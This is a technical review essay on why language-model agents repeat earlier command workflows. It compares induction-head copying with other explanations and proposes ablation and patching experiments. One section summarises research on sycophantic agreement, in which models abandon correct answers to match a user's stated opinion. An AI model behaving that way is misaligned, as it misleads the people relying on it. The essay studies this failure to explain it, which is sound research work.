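Qwen3-8B's average differed by 4 points between the six-round window and periodic clearing. The standard error was about 0.6 points for each method, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Average length can't explain it either, because both methods keep about six rounds on average. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to periodic clearing, which they say breaks a run of imitation, and report that clearing lowered diagonal attention by 7%.

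Clearing the history affects more than copying, however, because it also removes old observations and mistaken conclusions and increases attention to the instructions. In one household task, an agent got an unexpected result, decided that the task was impossible and kept issuing "exit" until the program cleared its history. The agent might have been copying "exit", but it might also have been acting on its earlier conclusion, which was still in its context. Keeping more history sometimes helped. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household tasks with its full history and 52.5 with six rounds.

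A test in the maze is better evidence of imitation. The agent always started from the same square, but its history contained four earlier moves that were either efficient (left, left, up, up) or a loop (right, left, right, left). After the looping moves, agents with a six-round window scored 3.1 and agents with periodic clearing scored 32.8. The four moves kept influencing the agent after they dropped out of the window, presumably because it had added similar moves of its own. This shows that earlier actions influence later ones. The test does little to show whether the agent is insensitive to outcomes, because the two histories contained different moves rather than the same moves with different results.

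### Training a model to resist its history

Wan and colleagues also trained models to act more as they do with a short history. At each sampled point, the model proposed one action from its full history, $a_{\text{long}}$, and another from recent rounds only, $a_{\text{short}}$. Training then taught the model to prefer the second action, using the short history $C$ as the input for both:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{short}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{short}}\mid C)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{long}}\mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{long}}\mid C)}\right]\right)$$

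Here $\pi$ is the model during training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour $a_{\text{short}}$ over $a_{\text{long}}$ more than the original did. The 8,000 training pairs carried no information about which action worked better.

In Qwen3-8B, training lowered diagonal attention by 14.5% with the full history and by 11% with the shorter histories. The average score rose by 4.6 points with the full history, 2.5 with six rounds and 3.6 with periodic clearing. The change in attention is small in absolute terms, since 11% of a 2% share is about 0.2 percentage points.

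Diagonal attention also fell by 10% more than attention to earlier replies as a whole. Wan and colleagues argue that training therefore acted specifically on imitation, since nothing in the method singles out the diagonal. But the causation could run the other way. If the trained model writes more varied replies, heads that match content will find fewer matches at the same positions, so diagonal attention will fall. Wan and colleagues claim only that their evidence makes a causal explanation plausible.

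The results for Llama make the link look weaker. Training with any of these three methods changed its average score by less than one point. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had less inertia to begin with, and in the crafting environment it repeated its last action 6% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen3-8B. But keeping the full history in that environment, instead of six rounds, lowered Llama's score by 19.1 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 3.8. If repetition were the main reason that long histories hurt performance, we would expect Qwen3-8B's score to fall more than Llama's.

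### Matching positions or matching content

A measure of diagonal attention can miss copying by induction heads, because it tracks position within each reply and induction heads match content. When an agent writes nearly the same reply twice, an induction head attends to the token after each match, which is one place off the diagonal, so the attention falls inside the five-token band and the measure detects it. If the second reply opens with a new 12-token remark about the failed deployment, every later match lies 12 places off the diagonal, and the measure misses the copying even if an induction head copies the rest word for word.

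The measure can also pick up attention that isn't induction. A head that attends a fixed distance from the start of each reply would produce a diagonal whatever the replies contained. Wan and colleagues found strong diagonals in the maze even though the replies were diverse. This is hard to explain by exact matching alone, although shared formatting could account for some of it.

Averaging over heads hides how many are involved. In a layer with 32 heads, the average would be about 2%, roughly the value for Qwen3-8B, if one head put 66% of its attention on the diagonal and the others put none there, or if every head put 2% there. Removing one head might matter a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The average also leaves out induction heads in earlier layers, although Wan and colleagues report similar trends there. It also can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses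 the tokens it attends to.

Models that are clearly stuck in a loop can show a different pattern. *LoopGuard* (2026) charts the attention of selected heads during loops in long text generation, with models that were not acting as agents. The charts show narrow vertical stripes, which means that successive new tokens attend to the same small part of the recent text. If a head were copying a passage in order, the chart would show a diagonal, because each new token would attend to the next position in the passage.

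### The decision to call a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) intervened on the choice between calling a tool and answering in text. In Qwen3-8B, that choice is visible in the first token of the reply, because every tool call begins with a special marker.

In one experiment, researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference. When they patched the residual stream entering layer 24 at the last prompt position from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the model called the tool on every held-out prompt.

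Averaging the difference over 300 pairs gave what they call the tool-call vector:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{n=1}^{300}\left(h_n^{\text{write}}-h_n^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

where $h_n$ is the residual stream at that point, and the labels stand for all the verbs of each kind. Adding $\mu$ made the model call the tool on all the held-out requests for discussion, and subtracting it stopped every call on the others.

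Gong and colleagues also tested the vector on real agent transcripts. These were telephone-support conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier tool calls. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a tool call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

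In layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference arose, attention heads contributed 22.3% of this signal and feed-forward blocks contributed 77.7%. Instructions describing the tool-call format gave the model a strong tendency to call tools, and verbs such as "discuss" suppressed that tendency. The model called a tool with probability 0.85 when the wording was neutral, compared with 0.004 when it was asked to discuss something.

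Three heads in layers 29 and 33 then helped turn the signal into the opening marker. On prompts that led to a call, they attended more to the format instructions. They may be copying the marker from those instructions, but that would be copying a format, not a step in a workflow.

This decision is also different from the choice to repeat a command. The same marker opens a call to `migrate` and a call to `rollback`, and the probability of repeating `migrate` is a product of two terms:

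$$P(\texttt{migrate})=P(\text{call})\times P(\texttt{migrate}\mid\text{call})$$

Suppose the model calls a tool with probability 0.9 and, when it does, chooses `migrate` with probability 0.6. It then repeats `migrate` 54% of the time. If subtracting the vector lowers the probability of calling a tool to 0.3, the repeat rate falls to 18%, but the preference for `migrate` over `rollback` may be unchanged. An agent can therefore repeat itself less without any change in copying. The vector was also derived from differences in the request. The support conversations show that the vector still works after a long history, but not that the history influences the model through that vector.

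### Which tool, and with which arguments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. They averaged a model's internal state over two or three requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the model's internal state as it processed a new request. This switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

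Wu and colleagues tested which components affect the model's choice of tool by replacing the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer, one at a time, with its output for a request that needed another tool. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the output of the strongest head changed the score of the original tool's first token by 6.48 on average, compared with 2.13 for the strongest feed-forward layer. In Qwen 3 4B, the corresponding changes were only 0.44 and 0.41, so no single component mattered much. Each request stood alone, with no earlier tool call to copy. The paper lists steering inside agent loops as untested.

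Their method also shows why the decision token matters. An edit at the last layer changes only the first token of the reply, so it couldn't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because both names start with `get`. In real transcripts, much of the choice can depend on later tokens. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports how patching between paired versions of an agent's transcript changed the log-probability of a command that moves a file, `mv` followed by the file's name. The file name accounted for 73% of the effect in Qwen3-8B and 70% in Qwen3.5-9B, and `mv` accounted for the rest.

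In the same experiments, much of the effect on the action in the middle layers came from the history. This result is the most relevant of these to repeated workflows, because it shows that earlier turns causally affect the next command. But the patches replaced everything at the chosen tokens, so they can't distinguish an induction head from any other component that uses the history.

### When patching fails in agents

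A model's next action is often harder to change than its decision to call a tool. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined the last 12 tokens of reasoning before an action. A readout trained on the model's internal state at those tokens predicted fairly well how decisively the model would choose (a rank correlation of 0.77). Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the whole state at those tokens produced it 20.8% of the time. Information that researchers can read from a model therefore does not necessarily determine its behaviour.

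*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that moved either the agent or its goal in recorded trajectories, then patched GPT-OSS-20B's internal state from one version into the other. Patching one layer at a time, at three different depths, never changed the action in 456 runs, while patching all layers together always changed it. The all-layer result may reveal little about the mechanism, since replacing enough of a model's state must eventually reproduce the other run, as Gao and Gao proved for keys and values. The single-layer result suggests that the information behind an action can be spread over several layers, in which case removing a few heads might also have little effect.

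### The untested role of induction heads

Searches of preprints found no study that removes or patches induction heads while a model continues an agent transcript, then measures whether the model repeats an earlier command. They also found none that compares the effect of such an intervention after a reported success with its effect after a reported failure. Gumaan studied only the text the models wrote and its probability, and Wan and colleagues did not use prefix-matching scores to identify individual heads.

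Experiments that remove induction heads use simpler material. Bajaj and colleagues removed up to 300 heads from models recalling lists of words and letters. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that removing 1% of induction heads modestly reduced a model's ability to recognise patterns in examples, while removing 3% destroyed it. They also found evidence that induction heads activate particular units in the feed-forward blocks, which then help produce repeated output. If agents work the same way, the feed-forward blocks would also contribute to repeated commands.

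Agents also pose a practical problem, because changing one action changes everything that follows. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an attempt to create matched runs of a web agent by removing its chosen action from the list of options and running it again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. The researchers concluded that two steps after the change, activations from one run could no longer be meaningfully inserted into the other. This problem doesn't arise when the experimenter writes the whole transcript in advance and measures only the next command, as Gumaan did.

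## What else could make a model repeat a workflow?

Without an experiment that disables induction heads in a working agent, we can't rule out several other explanations for repeated workflows. A model might issue `pull`, `test`, `migrate` and `deploy` a second time because it works out the same plan again, takes the earlier run as guidance, or learned the habit in training. It might also defer to what it or the user said earlier.

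### Working out the same steps again

A model given the same goal and tools may arrive at the same steps without using the earlier run. Yagubyan (2026) measured how similar such independent runs are in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each attempted 19 tasks ten times, starting afresh each time. One kind of task was to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

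To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If $d$ is that number and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the lengths of the sequences, their similarity is

$$1-\frac{d}{\max(k_1,k_2)}$$

If one run issues our four commands and another adds `backup` before `migrate`, then $d$ is 1, the longer sequence has five steps, and the similarity is 0.8. Similarity averaged 0.87 across all tasks and models, and 0.90 for tasks that chained three to five different tools, so the high average doesn't come only from tasks that needed a single call.

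The arguments agreed less, with an average of 0.69. This measure divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across both calls. It is stricter than the first measure because two calls with the same target but different versions, 42 and 43, score one third, and calls to different tools score zero. Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 therefore comes from how the two measures work.

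This is a high baseline for repeated workflows. An agent that uses the same tools in the same order on its second attempt may just be doing what a fresh agent would do. That would also fit the exact repeats Gumaan saw after deleting failed calls. The baseline is lower for vague requests, where the order of tools had a similarity of 0.79, and it also seems lower for open-ended searching. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in every ten identical runs.

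Arbitrary details can help distinguish copying from fresh planning. Suppose an agent named its backup file `backup_k7.sql` in the first run, and nothing in the task depends on that name. It would often reuse the name if it were copying from the transcript, but rarely if it were planning afresh. If the second run shares more of these details with the first than independent runs share with each other, the model is using the earlier text.

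### Following the earlier run on purpose

A user who pastes four commands into a request and asks for the same result probably wants the model to run those commands. A model that has learned to follow instructions could therefore repeat them. It may keep repeating them after a report of failure if the report doesn't change what the user seems to want.

An experimenter could test this by adding a sentence after the commands, either "use this procedure" or a note that the commands come from another team's log and are only for information. Because the sentence comes after the commands, a simple induction head would promote them about equally in both versions. A model that treats the commands as instructions should repeat them much less in the version with the note.

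A model might also have good reason to treat one failure as weak evidence against a sound procedure. Suppose that 95% of the procedures users provide are sound, that sound procedures fail 10% of the time because of passing faults, and that unsound ones fail 90% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the procedure is sound is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}\approx0.68$$

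Another attempt would then succeed about 64% of the time, so repeating the workflow could be the best choice. If the second attempt also fails, and the faults are independent, the probability that the procedure is sound falls to 0.19 and the chance that a third attempt succeeds falls to 25%.

A model that weighs evidence in this way should therefore repeat much less after a second failure, and retry more readily after a timeout than after an error that will clearly recur. A copying head would tend to promote the commands more after a second failure, because the transcript would contain two copies. The existing results for single calls don't fit careful weighing very well. A second failure made repetition more likely in the two small models that Gumaan tested, and the larger models that Woo and colleagues studied often failed to retry after temporary faults.

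### Habits from training

Training could also give a model a fixed routine, such as always running `migrate` after `test`. Yagubyan suggests that the consistent order of tools comes from such training, because the training data probably contain many tasks of the same kind, solved with the same tools but different names and dates. The experiment did not test this. A routine and a fresh plan would usually look the same unless the routine no longer suited the goal. If a release involved no database changes, a model planning afresh should leave out `migrate`, while a model following a routine might still run it. Neither a routine nor fresh planning would lead a model to follow an unusual order from a demonstration, as copying would.

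A different kind of habit, known from imitation learning, is to repeat whatever came before. In imitation learning, a system learns to choose the actions that an expert chose. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light, who keeps braking until the light turns green and then keeps accelerating. A system that always repeats the previous action would predict all of the driver's actions correctly except the first acceleration, but it would never leave the light if it drove the car itself.

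Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and propose that it arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the system can easily recover past actions from its input. They trained imitators on six simulated robots, using the two latest observations as input, and trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the error for the expert. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some imitators trained on a running robot never started moving.

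*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that imitators can develop this habit even when their input doesn't list past actions, because they learn to infer those actions from past observations. The problem has also been called "inertia" and "causal confusion". Researchers were still studying it in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), which describes one remedy, hiding past positions from the system in half of its training examples.

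Language models also begin by imitating, since pretraining teaches them to predict text that people wrote. Both of Wen and colleagues' conditions plausibly hold in pretraining, because earlier tokens are directly visible and text often repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. Many of these must be common words and punctuation, so the figure overstates how often copying a longer passage would help. A copying habit formed this way would fit Schmied and colleagues' suggestion that frequency bias comes from pretraining.

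The copycat account explains why training might reward repetition, and the induction circuit is one way for a network to carry it out, so both could be true. In the simplest case, though, a system that repeats its previous action would run `test` again after `test`, while an induction head would promote `migrate`. A system that had learned to predict each action from several earlier ones could also produce `migrate`, so behaviour alone would not distinguish it from an induction head.

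### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model may stick to its earlier reasoning even when new information should change it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied this by splitting problems into pieces and giving the model one piece per turn. In another version, the first message contained wrong values, which the user then corrected one by one. In one example, a user asked for the total cost of a man's physical therapy, and the model assumed without any basis that insurance would cover 80% of it. When the user later gave the hourly price, the model kept that assumption and answered $600 instead of $3,000.

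Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in each final reply resembled the reasoning in the reply before it. The ratings were mostly high, and their distribution was almost the same for good and bad histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were similar, and the pattern also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o3.

This looks like repetition regardless of outcome, but the comparison has a serious weakness. A history counted as "good" if it led to a correct final answer, even if the model got there by rejecting a faulty earlier reply, so the bad group contained only cases where the model had not recovered. A high rating also doesn't always indicate a mistake. A reply that kept the same logic and changed only the numbers was rated 4 out of 5, but that is often the right response to a corrected value. The conversations also contained no report that a procedure had failed.

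Other results are better evidence that earlier replies cause errors. Chen and colleagues selected problems that a model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. When the model got these problems wrong over several turns, GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by over 20% when information arrived piece by piece, but the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell by less than 7%. The models could often still find the right solution when given several attempts.

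Chen and colleagues then trained models to write final replies to which the original model would have assigned a high probability if it had received the whole problem in one message. After training, final replies still closely resembled the previous reply when the history was good, but less closely when the history was bad. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the corrected mathematics problems rose from 66.9% to 82.2%.

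The ratings compared reasoning, not exact wording, so the similarity doesn't require literal copying. Copying could still contribute, since the claim about insurance recurred in nearly the same words. To distinguish copying from a tendency to stick to earlier decisions, an experimenter could attribute the earlier run to another agent while keeping its text and position the same. A model that sticks to its own decisions should then repeat less, while a head that matches tokens should promote the commands about as strongly as before. Tsui's experiment with misplaced errors was similar, but it changed the text's position as well as its source.

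### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one, which researchers call sycophantic agreement. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their prompts, the user asked a multiple-choice science question and wrote, for instance, "I believe the answer is (B)". The model's reply began with the same words, up to the opening bracket. This was an easy task for an induction head, which only needed to find the matching words and copy the B.

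Chen and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading the opinion. They patched each head by replacing its output with the one from a run without the opinion, and found several influential heads in the first 17 of the model's 32 layers. Patching four of these "opinion heads" lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads.

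To check whether the opinion heads were induction heads, they scored all 1,024 heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Seven heads were in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying, but none was among the ten strongest opinion heads. The copying score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it could miss an early head whose output later layers turn into a token. In a second, more convincing test, the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, although the description shared no words with the answer.

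The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to retrieve that answer. When Chen and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, the probability of the original answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they moved a retrieval head's output. They report the induction test only for the opinion heads, so induction heads may still help with retrieval.

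Asking "Are you sure?" involved mostly different heads, with only four of the top ten in common. Several of these heads carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A user's doubt about a workflow might therefore affect the model through different components than a user's recommendation does.

These results concern facts and users' opinions, not an agent's earlier steps, but they show that a model can adopt something from its context without relying on typical induction heads, even when the words match exactly. Most of the same heads were already active in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect after instruction tuning. If deference to users caused repeated workflows, we would expect instruction tuning to strengthen the repetition too. In the one series of models in Gumaan's games study, copying was already clear in the base model,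 and a recorded failure encouraged repetition less after later training.

### Neurons that sustain repetition

Some units in the feed-forward blocks become more active when a model starts repeating itself. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui identified these repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing each unit's average activation over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after repetition began, across 1,000 texts. They then set groups of 250 such neurons to zero while the model classified sequences from ten examples. The table shows the resulting drop, in percentage points, in the share of patterned sequences that the model recognised.

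| Task | Neurons in middle layers removed | Neurons in late layers removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 3.8 | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 2.2 | 55.9 | 77.1 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 7.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| First word-pair task | 1.5 | 38.0 | 53.1 |
| Second word-pair task | 5.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 |

Removing both the late neurons and the induction heads lowered recognition by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues take this as support for their view that induction heads activate these neurons. But if the heads and neurons affected recognition only through that link, fully removing either would lower it as much as removing both. The larger drop from removing both suggests either that each removal was incomplete or that the heads and neurons also contribute separately.

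In free generation, removing repetition neurons in the late layers cut repetitive output by up to 40%. Removing neurons in the middle layers also reduced repetition, with little harm to classification or translation. Removing induction heads reduced repetition too, but removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, so many heads may be involved.

Repetition neurons sit in feed-forward blocks, so they depend on attention heads for the information that `migrate` followed `test`. This makes them a possible addition to the copying-head explanation rather than a complete alternative. The researchers identified them in texts where the same ten tokens had occurred at least three times at regular intervals. If the neurons mainly sustain repetition already under way, silencing them should do more to shorten long loops than to prevent the first repeat of a workflow.

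### Copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi built language models with an extra component that copies directly from the context. It assigns a probability to each earlier position and adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token, which gives a distribution $p_{\text{copy}}$. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

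where $v$ is a token and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each step. If the ordinary prediction gives `migrate` a probability of 0.2, the copying component gives it 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the final probability is 0.55.

They then tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a random sequence that appeared twice, counting every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 as an induction head. With 128 tokens in total, the models with the copying component had four such heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Two of the three designs predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the corresponding ordinary model with full attention did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

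Godey and Artzi conclude that the new component took over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. Ordinary models lack this component, so the result is little evidence of how they copy. The new component also finds earlier positions by comparing queries with keys, much as an attention head does, so the matching happens in a different part of the model but works in a similar way. Still, the result shows that two models can copy the same text through different circuits, and that the one with fewer induction heads can copy better. Accurate copying of a workflow is therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produced it.

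### Causes that can act together

Most of these explanations can be true alongside copying, unless one is meant to account for all of the repetition. Fresh planning, a learned routine, an apparent instruction and a reasonable decision to retry can each raise the logit of `migrate` while an induction head raises it further. Opinion heads could make a user's workflow more influential before later heads copy its commands. The copycat habit and the tendency to stick to an earlier answer are behaviours, so induction heads might help produce them.

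When two causes favor the same step, each can also make the other's effect harder to see. Suppose the model is choosing between `migrate` and `rollback`. Planning puts the logit of `migrate` ahead by 3, and copying adds another 2.84, so the model chooses `migrate` 99.7% of the time. Removing only copying would lower this to about 95%, and removing only planning would lower it to about 94%, but removing both would make the two choices equally likely. An experimenter who looked only at how often the model repeated the step would therefore think either cause was almost irrelevant. The change in log-odds would show the full contribution of each.

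## What experiment would show that copying heads are the cause?

Researchers do not appear to have tested the copying explanation on a repeated workflow, but the methods exist. An experimenter would need an open model, a set of transcripts that differ only in chosen respects, and a list of copying heads fixed in advance. Copying would be a convincing explanation for repetition that doesn't depend on the outcome if removing those heads undid most of the effect of showing the workflow, removing other heads undid much less, and the copying heads contributed about as much after a reported failure as after a reported success.

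### The transcripts

Each transcript opens with the same rule: after `test`, the agent should run `migrate` if the service was up after the last run and `rollback` if it was down. A record of the last run follows, in which the agent issued `pull`, `test`, `migrate` and `deploy`. One line gives the outcome, such as "Service after last run: down". The user then sets the task again. The experimenter writes the new run up to the output of `test`, so the model's next token is the decision token.

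The rule makes a different step correct after a failure. Without it, running `migrate` again could be a sensible retry, and repetition would be poor evidence of copying. Because the rule already specifies the next step, the reports can differ by a single word. An induction head could copy either command from the rule itself, so half the transcripts should state the rule's two parts in reverse order.

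| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reported outcome | Up, down or unknown |
| Position of the report | Before the recorded commands or after them |
| Wording of the recorded commands | The same names as in the new run, or `fetch`, `check`, `upgrade` and `release` |

Combining these gives 12 versions. When the record reports neither success nor failure, the rule doesn't determine the choice, so those versions show how the commands affect the model's preference. The reworded record describes the same steps in different words, so a head that needs exact matches has no earlier sequence to continue.

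The experimenter can control for the extra distance of a report placed first by adding unrelated text after the record in half the transcripts, then comparing the two positions at equal distances.

The baseline without a demonstration should keep the rule and the report but replace the four commands with a statement that a run took place. If the baseline also left out the report, the comparison would mix the effect of seeing the commands with the effect of knowing their results.

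### Measuring the choice

The natural measure is the log-odds of the repeated step against the alternative at the decision token:

$$L=\ln\frac{P(\texttt{migrate})}{P(\texttt{rollback})}$$

A positive $L$ means the model favors repeating the step. Corrective gain, by contrast, scores a whole call, including the tokens that the first one almost determines.

In this invented case, all three transcripts report a failure. The last column gives the probability of `migrate` if the two commands are the only options.

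| Condition | $L$ | Probability of `migrate` |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | −1.0 | 27% |
| Demonstration | 2.8 | 94% |
| Demonstration, with the copying heads ablated | 0.4 | 60% |

Showing the failed workflow raised $L$ by 3.8, and ablating the heads removed 2.4 of that. The heads' share of the effect is

$$\frac{2.8-0.4}{2.8-(-1.0)}=\frac{2.4}{3.8}\approx 63\%$$

The other 1.4 must come from components that the experimenter did not remove.

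This calculation assumes that the ablation has no effect when there is no demonstration. Suppose it also lowers the baseline from −1.0 to −1.5. With the heads ablated, the demonstration still raises $L$ by 1.9, half of the original 3.8, so the heads' share is 50% instead of 63%. The experimenter therefore has to run every ablation on the baseline as well.

Counting the model's most likely choices would miss the effect, because the model prefers `migrate` both before and after the ablation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 Small. The model was 99.5% accurate at copying the end of a repeated four-word sequence, so a small contribution from any head would be hard to detect from accuracy. On an arithmetic task its accuracy was zero, so no ablation could lower it. Ablation still changed the log-probability of the correct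 answer in both tasks.

The experimenter also needs to measure the heads' contribution after a reported success. If it is 2.5 after a success and 2.4 after a failure, the heads copy regardless of the outcome. If it is 2.5 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, the heads still copy, but something weakens them after a failure. Only the first result supports copying as an explanation for why the model repeats a workflow regardless of its outcome.

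### Choosing the heads

The experimenter should choose the heads using random tokens unrelated to releasing software. Choosing them by their effect on the workflow would be circular, since they would have been selected for having a large effect.

Choosing heads by the effect of disabling them could also select the wrong kind of head. Huang disabled each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn and used half of the examples to pick the five that mattered most for copying. On the other half, disabling one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But three of the five were in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads of the usual kind, which need a head in an earlier layer to record the preceding token. They may still supply something that copying needs.

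The random sequences should contain matches of different lengths. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The first gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the expected successor when a single token matched, but more than 0.7 when two or more matched. The second gave 0.7 after a single match. In real text with longer matches, the researchers replaced the earlier matching token with a random one. The first head's attention to the successor fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second's remained at 0.43. A test in which only one token recurs could therefore miss a head that matters when an agent repeats a long command.

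The list should also consider what heads write. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes an attempt to trace induction heads to the training examples that produced them. A prefix-matching score alone identified these examples less well than a measure of the whole head did.

Even a careful screen can miss relevant heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with roughly 1 billion parameters through training. Some early induction heads later began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. The screen no longer counted them as induction heads, but ablating them as a group showed that copying still depended on them. Finding the earlier occurrence is a step in some induction circuits, so the experimenter could list these heads separately and test them too.

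### Removing them

Ablation tests whether the heads are necessary. The simplest method is to set their outputs to zero, but this puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which could cause part of the effect, as Huang also notes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to replace a head's output with its average, because zero is an arbitrary value. The average should come from a wide range of agent transcripts. If it came only from records containing `migrate`, the averaged outputs might still promote that command.

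The main control is to ablate random heads from the same layers. Bajaj and colleagues drew their random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, which kept strong induction heads out of the control group. The experimenter should draw many random sets. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared the strongest induction head with only 24 random ones, so even if it beat all of them, the $p$-value could not be below 1/25, or 0.04. Huang drew 1,000 random sets.

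A separate ablation should remove function vector heads. The experimenter can keep the two groups apart by excluding heads that score highly on both measures, as Yin and Steinhardt did. If removing function vector heads lowers $L$ more than removing induction heads does, a general representation of the task probably matters more than copying the step.

The ablation should also damage copying more than other abilities. Huang's five heads did not clearly meet this requirement. Disabling them affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, about 27% did. For the workflow test, a good comparison task would be choosing a command from written instructions when the context contains no earlier run.

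A coding error can undermine an ablation experiment. In GPT-2, an attention block mixes its heads' outputs before passing them on. Huang found existing code that was meant to remove one head but instead deleted a slice of the mixture, which contained parts of every head's output. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

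### Blocking attention to the demonstrated steps

Ablating a head removes everything it does. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two tasks. For example, one head copies digits and completes certain web addresses. Ablating an induction head could therefore lower $L$ for reasons unrelated to copying `migrate`.

The experimenter can instead block attention, as Crosbie and Shutova did. At the decision token, the experimenter sets the chosen heads' attention scores for the recorded commands to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens no weight. The heads can still attend to the rule, the report and the new request. If $L$ falls about as much as it did after ablation, the heads' influence depends on attending to the recorded commands.

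Blocking attention to some tokens shifts it to others, because the weights still sum to one. A control should therefore block attention to an equal number of other tokens in the record. Information about `migrate` may also have spread to later tokens, such as the command's output, before the model reaches the decision token. Blocking attention to the whole record except the report would show how much the heads get from these other copies.

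### Patching between transcripts

Activation patching can reveal only what differs between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them can locate components that process the landmark, but not those that process English, because both prompts are in English.

The same limit applies to comparing a success transcript with a failure transcript. If induction heads copy regardless of the outcome, exchanging their outputs between the two transcripts should leave $L$ almost unchanged. An experimenter who tried only this comparison could wrongly conclude that the heads don't contribute to the repetition. To trace copying, the experimenter also needs a second pair of transcripts with the same reported failure but different steps.

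| Difference between the transcripts | What patching can locate | Prediction for outcome-insensitive copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Service up or down | Components that use the outcome | Little change in $L$ |
| `migrate` or `rollback` after the recorded `test` | Components that use the demonstrated step | Large change in $L$ |

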